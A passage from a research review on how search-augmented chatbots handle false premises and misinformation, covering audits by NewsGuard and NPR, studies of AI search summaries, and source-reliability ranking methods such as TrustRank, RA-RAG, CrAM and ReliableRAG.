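Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared nine models with and without search over Wikipedia. The test's false-premise category has 365 questions, some drawn from (QA)². About half have a false premise, and the rest are similar questions without one, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. A model passed a false-premise question if it gave no direct answer, for example by explaining that the question couldn't be answered.

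Search raised average accuracy on the sound questions from 50.8% to 65.3%, but it lowered the average pass rate on the false-premise questions from 69.6% to 60.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. The average for the other eight models fell only from about 68% to 64%, and two of them, Kimi K2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, improved slightly.

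The drop might be larger for popular misconceptions, because a search can return many pages that support the wrong answer. This is true of questions about body heat, but not of whether tigers lay eggs, since hardly any page claims that they do.

Xie and colleagues also examined the retrieved pages, this time for all their unanswerable questions, including ones about future events and ones that lacked necessary details. Six models passed only 16% to 20% of the time when all the evidence in those pages seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of it indicated that the question had no answer. Pages indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved.

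This doesn't prove that the pages caused the difference, because an obvious flaw in a question may be both easier for a model to detect and more likely to appear on a page. The team added ten artificial pages per question to the collection, each indicating that the question couldn't be answered, but the pass rate rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the new pages ranked poorly or that other pages outnumbered them. Pages that correct a myth often have the same problems. With live web search instead of Wikipedia, the average pass rate fell from 50.2% to 46.5%.

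### The cost of challenging the user

Developers can tell a model to look for false premises, but the model then tends to challenge true ones too. When Zhu and colleagues used an optimised cautionary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on their cancer questions rose from 41% to at least 80%. With the same prompt, the share it handled correctly fell from 96% to 68% on 150 questions that doctors had judged free of false premises.

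Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same trade-off across four benchmarks, including CREPE and (QA)². To find its cause, they gave the models each premise as a plain statement and asked whether it was true. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that could search the web. Syn-QA², one of the two tests in the table, generates its questions from a database of facts.

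| Test | Evidence | False premises rejected (%) | True premises accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-QA² | None | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| Syn-QA² | Web search | 93.7 | 76.3 |
| Cancer-Myth | None | 93.0 | 32.8 |
| Cancer-Myth | Web search | 96.0 | 31.0 |

Web search made little difference on either test. Gemini rejected nearly all the false premises about cancer, but it also rejected about two thirds of the true ones, so its high score partly reflects a tendency to reject premises whether or not they are true. The true premises were unusually hard, though, because they came from questions that a language model had written to contain a false premise but in which doctors found none.

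False alarms matter because most questions have no false premise. Wang and colleagues read 100 real chatbot questions and found false premises in about 13%, a rough estimate from a small sample. Suppose 130 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and a system checks one premise per question as accurately as Gemini did on Syn-QA² with web search. It would correctly challenge 122 questions and wrongly challenge 206, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

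The team combined performance on the two kinds of question into one score:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

By this measure, asking the question without any instruction about false premises worked best. But the formula counts a missed myth and an unnecessary correction as equally bad. The two groups of questions would have equal weight if each false-premise question counted as much as 6.7 sound ones. That weighting seems reasonable for a patient who might refuse cancer treatment because of a myth, but not for a low-stakes question about hats.

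Some prompts reduce accuracy on answerable questions less. In tests by Xie and colleagues, three prompting methods lowered it by less than 2 points and raised the average pass rate on unanswerable questions by 10 to 13 points. If 13% of questions were unanswerable, those gains and losses would roughly cancel out. The prompts would then be worth using if catching false premises mattered even modestly more than answering the other questions correctly.

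## How often do current chatbots with search repeat false claims?

In recent tests on false news stories, chatbots with search repeated the falsehood or failed to correct it clearly in about a fifth to a third of their answers. The rate depends on the claims, the wording of the questions and what counts as a failure. Most of these stories were weeks or months old. There is much less evidence about long-standing myths, such as the one about body heat, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for them.

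### State propaganda

In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates websites, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. Each chatbot answered a neutral question about each story, such as whether an event happened, and a leading one, such as why it happened, giving 180 answers in total. NewsGuard supplied the stories and its own fact-checks, and NPR scored the answers.

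NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* lists three tests for each answer:

- Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the premise or its source at any point?
- Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer counted as a debunk if it passed all three checks, a complete failure if it failed all three, and "muddled" otherwise. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots challenged the premise.

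NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. For this comparison, an answer failed only if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed if all its relevant links repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while AI summaries failed more often.

This comparison is lenient to both search results and chatbots. A page of links could pass because of one article that gave only background, even if the top result repeated the false story. A chatbot could pass with a late caveat. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI wrongly attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point* and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

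AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably didn't come from avoiding propaganda sites. The chatbots sometimes assessed these sources, as when ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. But Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded.

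AI summaries varied by search engine. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions, so its result is based on a small sample. NPR shared the searches that failed on Bing with Microsoft and reported that they no longer produce a summary there.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The first objection is partly fair for muddled answers, which NPR did not count as debunks even when they contained accurate information. It is weaker for complete failures, which by definition had no accurate analysis of the premise or its source. The second objection is fair in that the test doesn't measure how often ordinary users see false answers, but the test does show what happens when someone asks about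 a false story, which is when a correction matters most.

### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard has run a similar test since 2024. It takes ten false claims that are spreading online and writes three prompts about each. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, one prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

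NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which made chatbots more willing to answer questions about the news but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

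The chatbots answered only 69% of the prompts in 2024, so 26% of their answers (18/69) repeated a false claim. That share rose to 35%, a clear increase but far from double. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) also gives a failure rate that counts refusals as well as false claims, and that rate fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots therefore became more likely both to repeat a false claim and to debunk one.

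Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer. If the chatbots had kept the same results on the 69% of prompts they answered in 2024, they would have to have repeated the false claim in 17 of every 31 newly answered prompts, and debunked it in the other 14, to reach the 2025 totals. Someone who would have looked elsewhere after a refusal might be worse off with those odds.

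The July 2025 results make the trend less certain. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers 11 chatbots and gives a much lower rate than the next month's audit of ten. The table shows all three results, with the last column calculated from its other columns.

| Month | Repeated the claim (%) | Declined to answer (%) | Debunked the claim (%) | False share of answers given (%) |
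|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 26 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

NewsGuard's anniversary comparison showed that the share of false answers rose over the year, but a comparison published a month earlier would have shown a fall. The chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in one month. More likely, some claims are much harder to debunk than others, and ten claims are too few to average out the difference.

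One of the August 2025 claims was that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact. If they did so for all three prompts, this claim accounts for 6 of the 35 percentage points.

The scores for individual chatbots are even less certain, since each is based on 30 answers. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. The difference between Claude (3 answers) and Pi (17 answers) is probably real, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers, which could be due to chance.

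More recently, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. This is the latest overall rate in NewsGuard's public summaries, as its summary of a May audit of the same chatbots gives no percentage. A different set of ten claims could easily produce a fall from 35% to 28%.

NewsGuard sells its ratings and data to AI companies, so it benefits from a high failure rate, and it also chooses the claims and grades the answers. Its results may still be right. NPR graded its own test and found that chatbots failed to debunk a similar share of stories, about a quarter. But NPR's stories also came from NewsGuard, so the two tests are not fully independent.

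NewsGuard's overall rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use because it includes malicious prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a propaganda article already knows what they want it to contain. The rates for neutral and leading prompts are more relevant to people who want to know whether a story is true.

### Other tests on the news

Chatbots sometimes still accept false claims and fake images after fact-checkers have corrected them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after it published articles about them. Several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT accepted fakes as real, including an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission. After Full Fact published its articles, two of the Gemini models still accepted that picture, and Grok still accepted a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian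 power plant.

Many of these questions required the chatbot to recognise an image or video, which is a different skill from judging a written claim. Searching for a rumour's wording can find a fact-check, but a chatbot that misidentifies an image may never search for the right words.

Results also vary by region and by how the question is worded. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on emerging news and found large regional differences in accuracy and "acute fragility under imperfect prompts". In NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing*, Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time. An average across chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how a particular chatbot will answer a particular question.

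### How accurate are AI summaries?

Researchers measure whether an AI summary is accurate separately from whether its cited pages support it, because a summary can repeat a false claim from a cited page or make a true claim that its cited pages don't support.

The AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to the *Times* article, republished in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer Gemini model. But the share of right answers that the cited pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

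Google replied that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in the benchmark would affect both rounds, so they don't explain the improvement. The second objection matters more here. SimpleQA mostly tests for missing facts, so the 91% isn't a success rate on misconceptions. For example, one question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's summary gave 1987 instead of 1986, and one of the pages it cited gave both years, but there is no popular myth about the date.

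*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a Washington University study, measured only whether the cited pages supported each claim. About one in nine claims lacked that support. Of all the claims, 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages and 2.7% contradicted one of them. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than the measured 11.0%, because the team didn't collect text from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some other claims were about weather forecasts or school closures that had changed by the time the team saved the page.

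*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate of support. In September 2026, the researchers gave Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Google showed a summary for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

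The two studies differ even more on health alone, where the Washington University team found support for 94.8% of claims. That figure comes from only 74 summaries, for searches that were trending at the time. HealthBench questions are longer and more complicated, averaging 44 words. The studies also used different software, and the classifier in the HealthBench study was stricter than human readers. The Washington University team compared each claim with every page the summary cited, while Agnoli and colleagues relied on the citations attached to each statement.

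Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against the doctors' lists. The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than false statements. The summaries did much better on emergencies, where 95% advised the user to get care with appropriate urgency.

For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. Google's summaries made at least one such claim 22.2% of the time. This figure covers only questions where a doctor had foreseen a particular mistake, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of all health summaries are dangerous. But popular misconceptions are among the mistakes a doctor would be most likely to foresee, so this is probably the most relevant number in the study.

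A summary's accuracy had almost no relationship to how well its citations supported it. Summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write mostly from what it learned in training, or write an answer first and then look for pages to cite. They couldn't test either explanation because they had no answers from the same model without search.

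A summary may repeat a myth from the model's training even when its cited pages don't contain it. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, Google's summary advised keeping the child awake. None of the cited pages gave that instruction. It is familiar folk advice, so it may well have come from training.

The two studies' findings about source quality are compatible. The Washington University team found that Google's summaries cited more credible sites than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible sites than the top three links. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that the summaries cited slightly less credible pages than the top five results. The summaries leave out much of the weak material further down the page, but they don't improve on the links people are most likely to click.

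On health questions, Google's summaries cited only 44% of the pages in the top five results. The summaries favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more government sites and academic health systems, such as the Cleveland Clinic.

### Older false claims

Vykopal and colleagues come closest to testing chatbots with search on long-standing misconceptions. In the second half of 2025, they took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. Many had circulated for years, such as the claims that vaccines alter human DNA and that coughing loudly helps during a heart attack. Others were recent, and a few were true, such as the claim that vitamin A can help treat measles.

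The researchers put each claim to ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and later GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six ways. Three prompts came from a user checking the claim, and three from a user who believed it. The researchers then looked up ratings for the cited websites, mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, and calculated:

credibility rate = citations of credible sites / citations of all rated sites

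They also used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported each factual statement. The table shows the averages, including the share of statements supported by a credible site.

| Chatbot | Credible sources (%) | Low-credibility sources (%) | Statements supported (%) | Supported by a credible site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 2.3 | 82.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4 | 2.0 | 84.5 | 75.5 |
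| Perplexity | 86.3 | 0.7 | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0 | 1.1 | 74.1 | 71.6 |

Low-credibility sites were rare among the cited sources, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, compared with Perplexity's 6. As a result, 15% of GPT-5's conversations and 3.5% of Perplexity's cited at least one disinformation site. Qwen Chat seldom cited a low-credibility site, but when it did, about 60% of the answer's factual statements relied on such sites.

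The share of low-credibility sources depended more on the topic than on the user's apparent beliefs. For GPT-5, it was 0.9% on health and 3.4% on climate change. The chatbots' answers about Ukraine contained around 130 citations of disinformation sites in total, roughly three quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the prompts were a believer's instead of a fact-checker's. For the other three chatbots, the share changed by a third of a percentage point or less.

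GPT-5 switched itself into a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% had low credibility, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the rest. Reasoning may have helped it choose better sources. But GPT-5 selected which conversations used this mode, so they may also have been about claims with better sources available.

Vykopal and colleagues did not score whether the chatbots' answers were right, so their results don't show how often the chatbots repeated a false claim. A chatbot can cite a propaganda site to reject its claims, or cite a respectable site that repeats a myth. The study counted government websites as credible, which would include Lake Jackson's.

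The results suggest that these chatbots usually find corrections when they exist. About 89% of ChatGPT's conversations cited at least one fact-checking site, as did 80% of Perplexity's and 63% of Qwen Chat's. These rates are high partly because the tested claims came from fact-checking articles, so every claim had an article to find, which isn't true of claims about many folk remedies.

Studies that score answers about older subjects give very different results. Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, asked four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT, the lowest scorer, got 86%. The questions came from a government information website and covered vaccination in general, so many of them tested facts that no popular myth contradicts.

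Models did much worse on myths about autism. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that language models gave the wrong answer to 44.8% of 28 items, compared with 36.2% for people. The models did better than people on widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism, but worse on claims about autistic people's abilities and feelings, such as that they have no empathy. Nearly a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have taught them things that models can't easily learn from text.

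The autism study compared models with people, rather than answers with and without search, so it can't show whether retrieval would have helped. Its error rate is far higher than the 8% to 24% that Koopman and Zuccon found for psychological myths without retrieved passages. The two studies used different models and lists of myths, and a model's score depends heavily on which myths the list includes.

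The rates for news stories can't be used to estimate how often chatbots repeat popular misconceptions, because new rumours are more likely than famous myths to fall into data voids, where searches find little reliable information. Chatbots with search should therefore repeat famous myths less often than the false stories in NewsGuard's audits, but they could repeat common false beliefs more often if nobody has corrected them.

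## How does ranking sources by reliability work, and how much does it help?

Relevance can't separate true pages from false ones, so reliability ranking adds another score that estimates how likely a source or page is to be right. A system can use this score to choose which sites to search, reorder the results, label documents for the model, reduce a document's influence on the answer, or give some documents more votes than others.

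In tests where researchers planted one false document among several true ones, the best methods recovered all the lost accuracy when the reliability scores were perfect. When a language model assigned the scores, they recovered between two thirds and nine tenths of it. None of those tests used popular misconceptions.

### Links from trusted sites

The most direct way to score a site's reliability is to have people rate it, as NewsGuard does for news sites. People can check only a small part of the web, so researchers have looked for ways to extend a few human judgments to many sites.

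Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, did this with links. They adapted PageRank, a popularity measure that gives a site a high score when other high-scoring sites link to it. In TrustRank, trust starts at a small set of "seed" sites that a person has checked, and flows from there along links:

trust(p) = 0.85 × Σ [trust(q) / links(q)] + 0.15 × seed(p)

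The sum covers every site q that links to site p, and links(q) is the number of sites that q links to. The value of seed(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if p is a seed, and zero otherwise. Trust decreases with distance from the seeds because a site passes only a fraction of its score to each site it links to. If a university's site has a trust score of 0.02 and links to ten others, each of them gains 0.85 × 0.02 / 10, or 0.0017.

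The team applied TrustRank to 31 million sites in the index of AltaVista, an early search engine. Gyöngyi checked 1,250 candidate seed sites by hand and kept 178, all with a clear owner such as a government body, a university or a company. The team then divided the 31 million sites into 20 groups by PageRank, did the same by TrustRank, and checked a sample for spam. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups had almost none.

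Spam here means pages built to fool search engines, not pages that are wrong. Lake Jackson's website isn't spam, and a city government is the kind of owner the team looked for when choosing seeds. TrustRank also can't score sites that nobody links to, which made up more than 13 million of the 31 million sites. Wu, Goel and Davison add in *Topical TrustRank* that the seeds may cover some topics poorly and that the method favours larger communities. They recommend calculating trust separately for each topic.

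### Agreement with known facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) scored sources by the accuracy of their statements instead of by their links. They point out that gossip sites often have a high PageRank, while some little-known sites are very accurate. Their software extracted 2.8 billion three-part statements from the web, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

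The method estimates which statements are true and which sources are accurate, and each estimate depends on the other. It starts with every source's accuracy set to 80% and calculates the probability that each statement is true. It then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. This produced scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

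The extraction software made far more mistakes than the pages did, so Dong and colleagues estimated its errors separately to avoid penalizing pages that the software had misread. More than a billion pages yielded only one statement each, too few to judge a page by, so the team pooled pages from the same website. Lake Jackson's advice on cold weather might then share a score with the city's probably accurate pages about its mayor and parks.

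### Agreement between documents, and the model's own judgement

Some methods score documents after retrieving them, so they don't need a record of each site. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher score to documents that agree with the others, on the theory that credible documents resemble one another. Pages that repeat the same myth also resemble one another, so this method could give them high scores too.

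A language model can also rate each document. This takes little effort and works for sites that no person has rated. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that retrieval is meant to supply knowledge the model lacks, so it makes little sense to filter documents by what the model already knows. The objection is strongest for misconceptions, because a model that has learned a myth may give a low score to a document that corrects it.

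A separate scoring step is still useful even if the model has some information about its sources, because models make little use of that information when answering.

### A weighted vote

Once a system has reliability scores, it can combine conflicting pages by a weighted vote. Dong and colleagues' method includes a formula for the weights. It is simplest for a question with two possible answers that are equally likely at the start, when the sources make their mistakes independently. A page that is right with probability r then has this weight:

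weight = ln(r / (1 − r))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and r / (1 − r) is the odds that the page is right. Adding the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds, as in the earlier example of three independent reports. A page with a reliability of 0.5 has a weight of zero because it is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose a search about body heat returns eight pages that repeat the myth and two that correct it. The table shows the result for two sets of reliability scores.

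| Reliability of myth pages | Reliability of correct pages | Total weight for myth | Total weight for correct answer | Probability of correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.78 | 1.69 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.61 | 4.39 | 94 |

The last column depends on the difference between the two totals:

probability of correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(myth total − correct total))

When all ten pages are equally reliable, the myth gets a probability of 99.4% because eight of them repeat it. In the second row, the myth pages are barely better than chance, and each correct page counts as much as about 11 of them. One correct page would be enough to outweigh all eight, but the correct answer would then have a probability of only 64%.

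Dong and colleagues' full formula allows for n possible wrong answers and gives a page with accuracy r a weight of ln(n × r / (1 − r)). In their example, four pages state that Barack Obama is American and two that he is Kenyan, each page is 60% accurate, and there are ten possible wrong answers. The probability that he is American is then 99.5%. With only one possible wrong answer, it would be 69%. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because independent mistakes would rarely coincide. When a myth is popular, most mistaken pages give the same wrong answer, so n = 1 is a better fit.

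The independence assumption is harder to fix. Dong and colleagues say that methods for detecting copied claims existed, but that nobody had made them work for billions of sources.

### RA-RAG, step by step

The scores of 0.55 and 0.9 in the example are invented. Hwang and colleagues' system, RA-RAG, estimates such scores by comparing sources with one another, without human fact-checkers. It does this before any user asks a question:

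1. Write test questions based on the sources' documents. A document claiming that 5G networks cause COVID-19 leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?"
2. Have a language model answer each question several times, using one source's documents each time. If a source has nothing relevant, the answer is "I don't know".
3. Hold a vote on each question, with every source counting equally.
4. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that matched the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
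5. Give the more reliable sources more weight, vote again, and repeat until the weights settle.

The weights in the last step come from a simpler formula than Dong's, in which N is the number of sources:

weight = N × reliability − 1

When a user asks a question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four relevant ones. The model answers from each source separately. Other software discards answers that the documents don't support and groups those that mean the same thing. The group with the most weight determines the final answer.

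In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A majority vote would choose 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, for a combined weight of 1.48. It had estimated the reliability of the source that gave 2017 at 0.89, for a weight of 4.34, so it correctly chose 2017.

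Consulting only four sources can change which answer wins. In the second body heat case, if each page comes from a different source, RA-RAG gives a myth page a weight of 10 × 0.55 − 1 = 4.5 and a correct page a weight of 8. If all ten pages voted, the myth would win by 36 to 16, even though the logarithmic weights favour the correct answer. With only the four most reliable sources, the correct answer wins by 16 to 9. Hwang and colleagues introduced the limit to save computation, but it also stops many mediocre sources from outvoting a few good ones.

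The tests used simulated sources, each with a set mixture of true and false documents. On a collection of real Google queries, GPT-4o mini answered 59.7% correctly with five sources, 72.7% with ten and 76.8% with 1,000. Some of this gain comes from coverage, since each source had relevant documents for only about 60% of the questions. Taking a vote across all 1,000 sources raised accuracy slightly, to 78.0%, but the model had to process about 627,000 tokens per question instead of 5,400.

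In a harsher test, each of nine sources was either 90% or 10% reliable. A simple majority vote did much worse once more than four were only 10% reliable, while RA-RAG's accuracy did not fall much.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources. They turned each claim from these sources into a yes/no question and had GPT-4o mini answer it using 20 Google News results.

| Source | Estimated reliability (%) | Actual reliability (%) | Claims judged correctly (%) |
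|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5 | 16.5 | 94.9 |
| Politician B | 53.9 | 60.6 | 93.2 |
| Breaking-news account on X | 66.0 | 73.8 | 79.5 |

These estimates are close, but the politicians' claims were easy to check. They came from PolitiFact, so Google News may well have returned PolitiFact's own verdicts. Fewer reports were available on the X account's posts, and the model judged those posts less accurately. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to compare a claim with. The method also depends on the first, unweighted vote being right more often than not, and a widely shared myth could prevent that.

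### Labels, deletion and attention

Most systems give the model all the documents at once instead of holding a vote among them, so the scores have to affect how the model uses the documents. The easiest way is to add each document's score to the prompt as a label. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) introduced a method called CAG, which trains a model to take such labels into account. Hwang and colleagues object that CAG's labels rely on a source's reputation, which many sources don't have and which may not match their accuracy.

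Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, change the model's attention instead. The attention heads give each earlier word a weight, and CrAM multiplies these weights by the score of the document that the word came from, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If three documents score 10, 7 and 1, their rescaled scores are 1, 0.67 and 0, so the adjusted heads ignore the last document. They would also ignore the weakest of three good documents with scores of 10, 9 and 8, because the formula always rescales the lowest score to 0.

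CrAM adjusts only some of the model's attention heads. To choose them, the researchers gave the model questions with one false document, made one head at a time ignore that document, and picked the heads for which this most reduced the probability of the false answer. Llama 3 8B answered 64.4% of trivia questions correctly when they adjusted only these heads, compared with 51.5% when they adjusted every head.

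In the main test, models received four Wikipedia passages and one false news article written by GPT-3.5. Either every document had the ideal score, or GPT-3.5 assigned the scores. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the trivia questions.

| Use of the scores | Ideal scores (%) | GPT-3.5's scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Scores written in the prompt | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Low-scoring documents deleted | 64.3 | 57.7 |
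| CrAM | 64.4 | 62.2 |

With ideal scores, deletion leaves just the four Wikipedia passages, so the 64.3% is the model's accuracy with those alone. CrAM does no better than that. It does better than deletion when the scores contain mistakes, because deletion then removes some good documents completely.

Llama 3 scored 55.7% with no documents. With retrieved documents, it scored lower than that when given written labels based on GPT-3.5's scores, and only slightly higher when low-scoring documents were deleted. For the older Llama 2 13B, labels in the prompt lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 23.1%, even though the scores were ideal.

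On another set of questions, CrAM scored 36.9% with the false article included, higher than the model's 33.1% with the true passages alone. Deng and colleagues think this happened because some false articles named the right answer in order to deny it, for example by stating that the first physics Nobel laureate "was not Roentgen, but Einstein". With less attention on the article, the model could still pick up the name Roentgen. A debunking page names a myth in order to deny it, so if the page mistakenly received a low reliability score, the model might pick up only the myth.

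### Scoring single claims

A page can be right about most things and wrong about one, so a score for the whole page may be too coarse. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, break each document into three-part statements like those in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. A language model uses its own knowledge to score each statement's credibility, and the system combines this with the statement's relevance to the question:

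reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

Another model then links the best statements into a chain that answers the question. The researchers designed this for questions that require several facts. One question was which cartoon character, created in 1934, Walt Disney had allowed the University of Oregon to use as its mascot. The planted false document stated that, "contrary to popular belief", the character was Mickey Mouse. The false article in *Synthetic Web* has a similar style. ReliableRAG, which used ideal scores in this example, ranked the false statement low. It linked a statement about Disney's agreement with the university to one dating Donald Duck to 1934, and correctly answered Donald Duck.

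The next table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 1,000 such questions, each with one false document. One version of ReliableRAG gives the model only the chosen statements, and the other gives it the full documents they came from.

| Method | Ideal scores (%) | Model's scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No use of scores | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Scores written in the prompt | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| ReliableRAG, statements | 53.4 | 40.3 |
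| ReliableRAG, full documents | 55.1 | 32.3 |

Without the false document, ordinary retrieval scored 49.9%. ReliableRAG beat that when given ideal reliability scores, but part of the gain comes from organising the facts well rather than from avoiding falsehoods. When a small model, GLM-4-Flash, assigned the reliability scores, the methods in the table that use them lost about 10 to 23 points. Deleting documents with low reliability scores gave 38.6%, less than two points below the better version of ReliableRAG.

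GLM-4-Flash was much better at judging whole documents than single statements. Given a random Wikipedia document and a random planted false document, it scored the Wikipedia document higher about 86% of the time, where chance is 50%. For statements from the two kinds of document, the figure was 67%, which somewhat understates its ability because planted documents also contain true statements that deserve a high score.

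In a simplified version of the system, replacing GLM-4-Flash with the more capable Qwen3.5-35B as the judge raised accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. But these questions cover facts such as who created a cartoon character, which a stronger model is likely to have learned. On a popular myth, a stronger model is a better judge only if it has learned the correction.

The two studies disagree about CrAM. When the scores came from a model, CrAM clearly beat labels in the prompt in Deng's tests but did worse than labels in Jiang's. The studies used different questions and scoring models, and each team found that its own method worked best. Both teams also found that nearly every method did worse with a model's scores than with ideal ones, though the size of the gap varied, so the quality of the scores limits what any method that uses them can achieve.

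### Reordering health results

For some subjects, a system can check pages against a trusted collection instead of relying on a model's memory. Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG*, use PubMed Central, a free archive of medical journal articles. Their system finds the ten most relevant sentences in the archive, and a language model uses them to write a 64-word answer with references. The system then scores every web page by how far it supports this answer and how similar it is in meaning:

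accuracy score = 0.65 × support + 0.35 × similarity

final score = 0.45 × relevance + 0.55 × accuracy score

The measure of support matters because the tests of embedding models showed that similarity alone barely separates a claim from its denial. This approach ranks a page by what it states rather than by who published it, so with a good reference answer about body heat, it could rank Lake Jackson's page low without treating the city's whole website as unreliable.

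A combined measure of relevance and credibility for the top ten results rose from 0.205 with BM25 to 0.272 on COVID-19 questions from the TREC Health Misinformation track, and from 0.192 to 0.270 on a second set of health questions. An earlier method that compared pages directly with journal articles had reached 0.246 and 0.232 on the two sets, so the written answer accounts for only part of the improvement. Upadhyay and Viviani measured the ranking and did not test whether a model that reads the reordered pages gives better answers.

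### Searching only chosen sites
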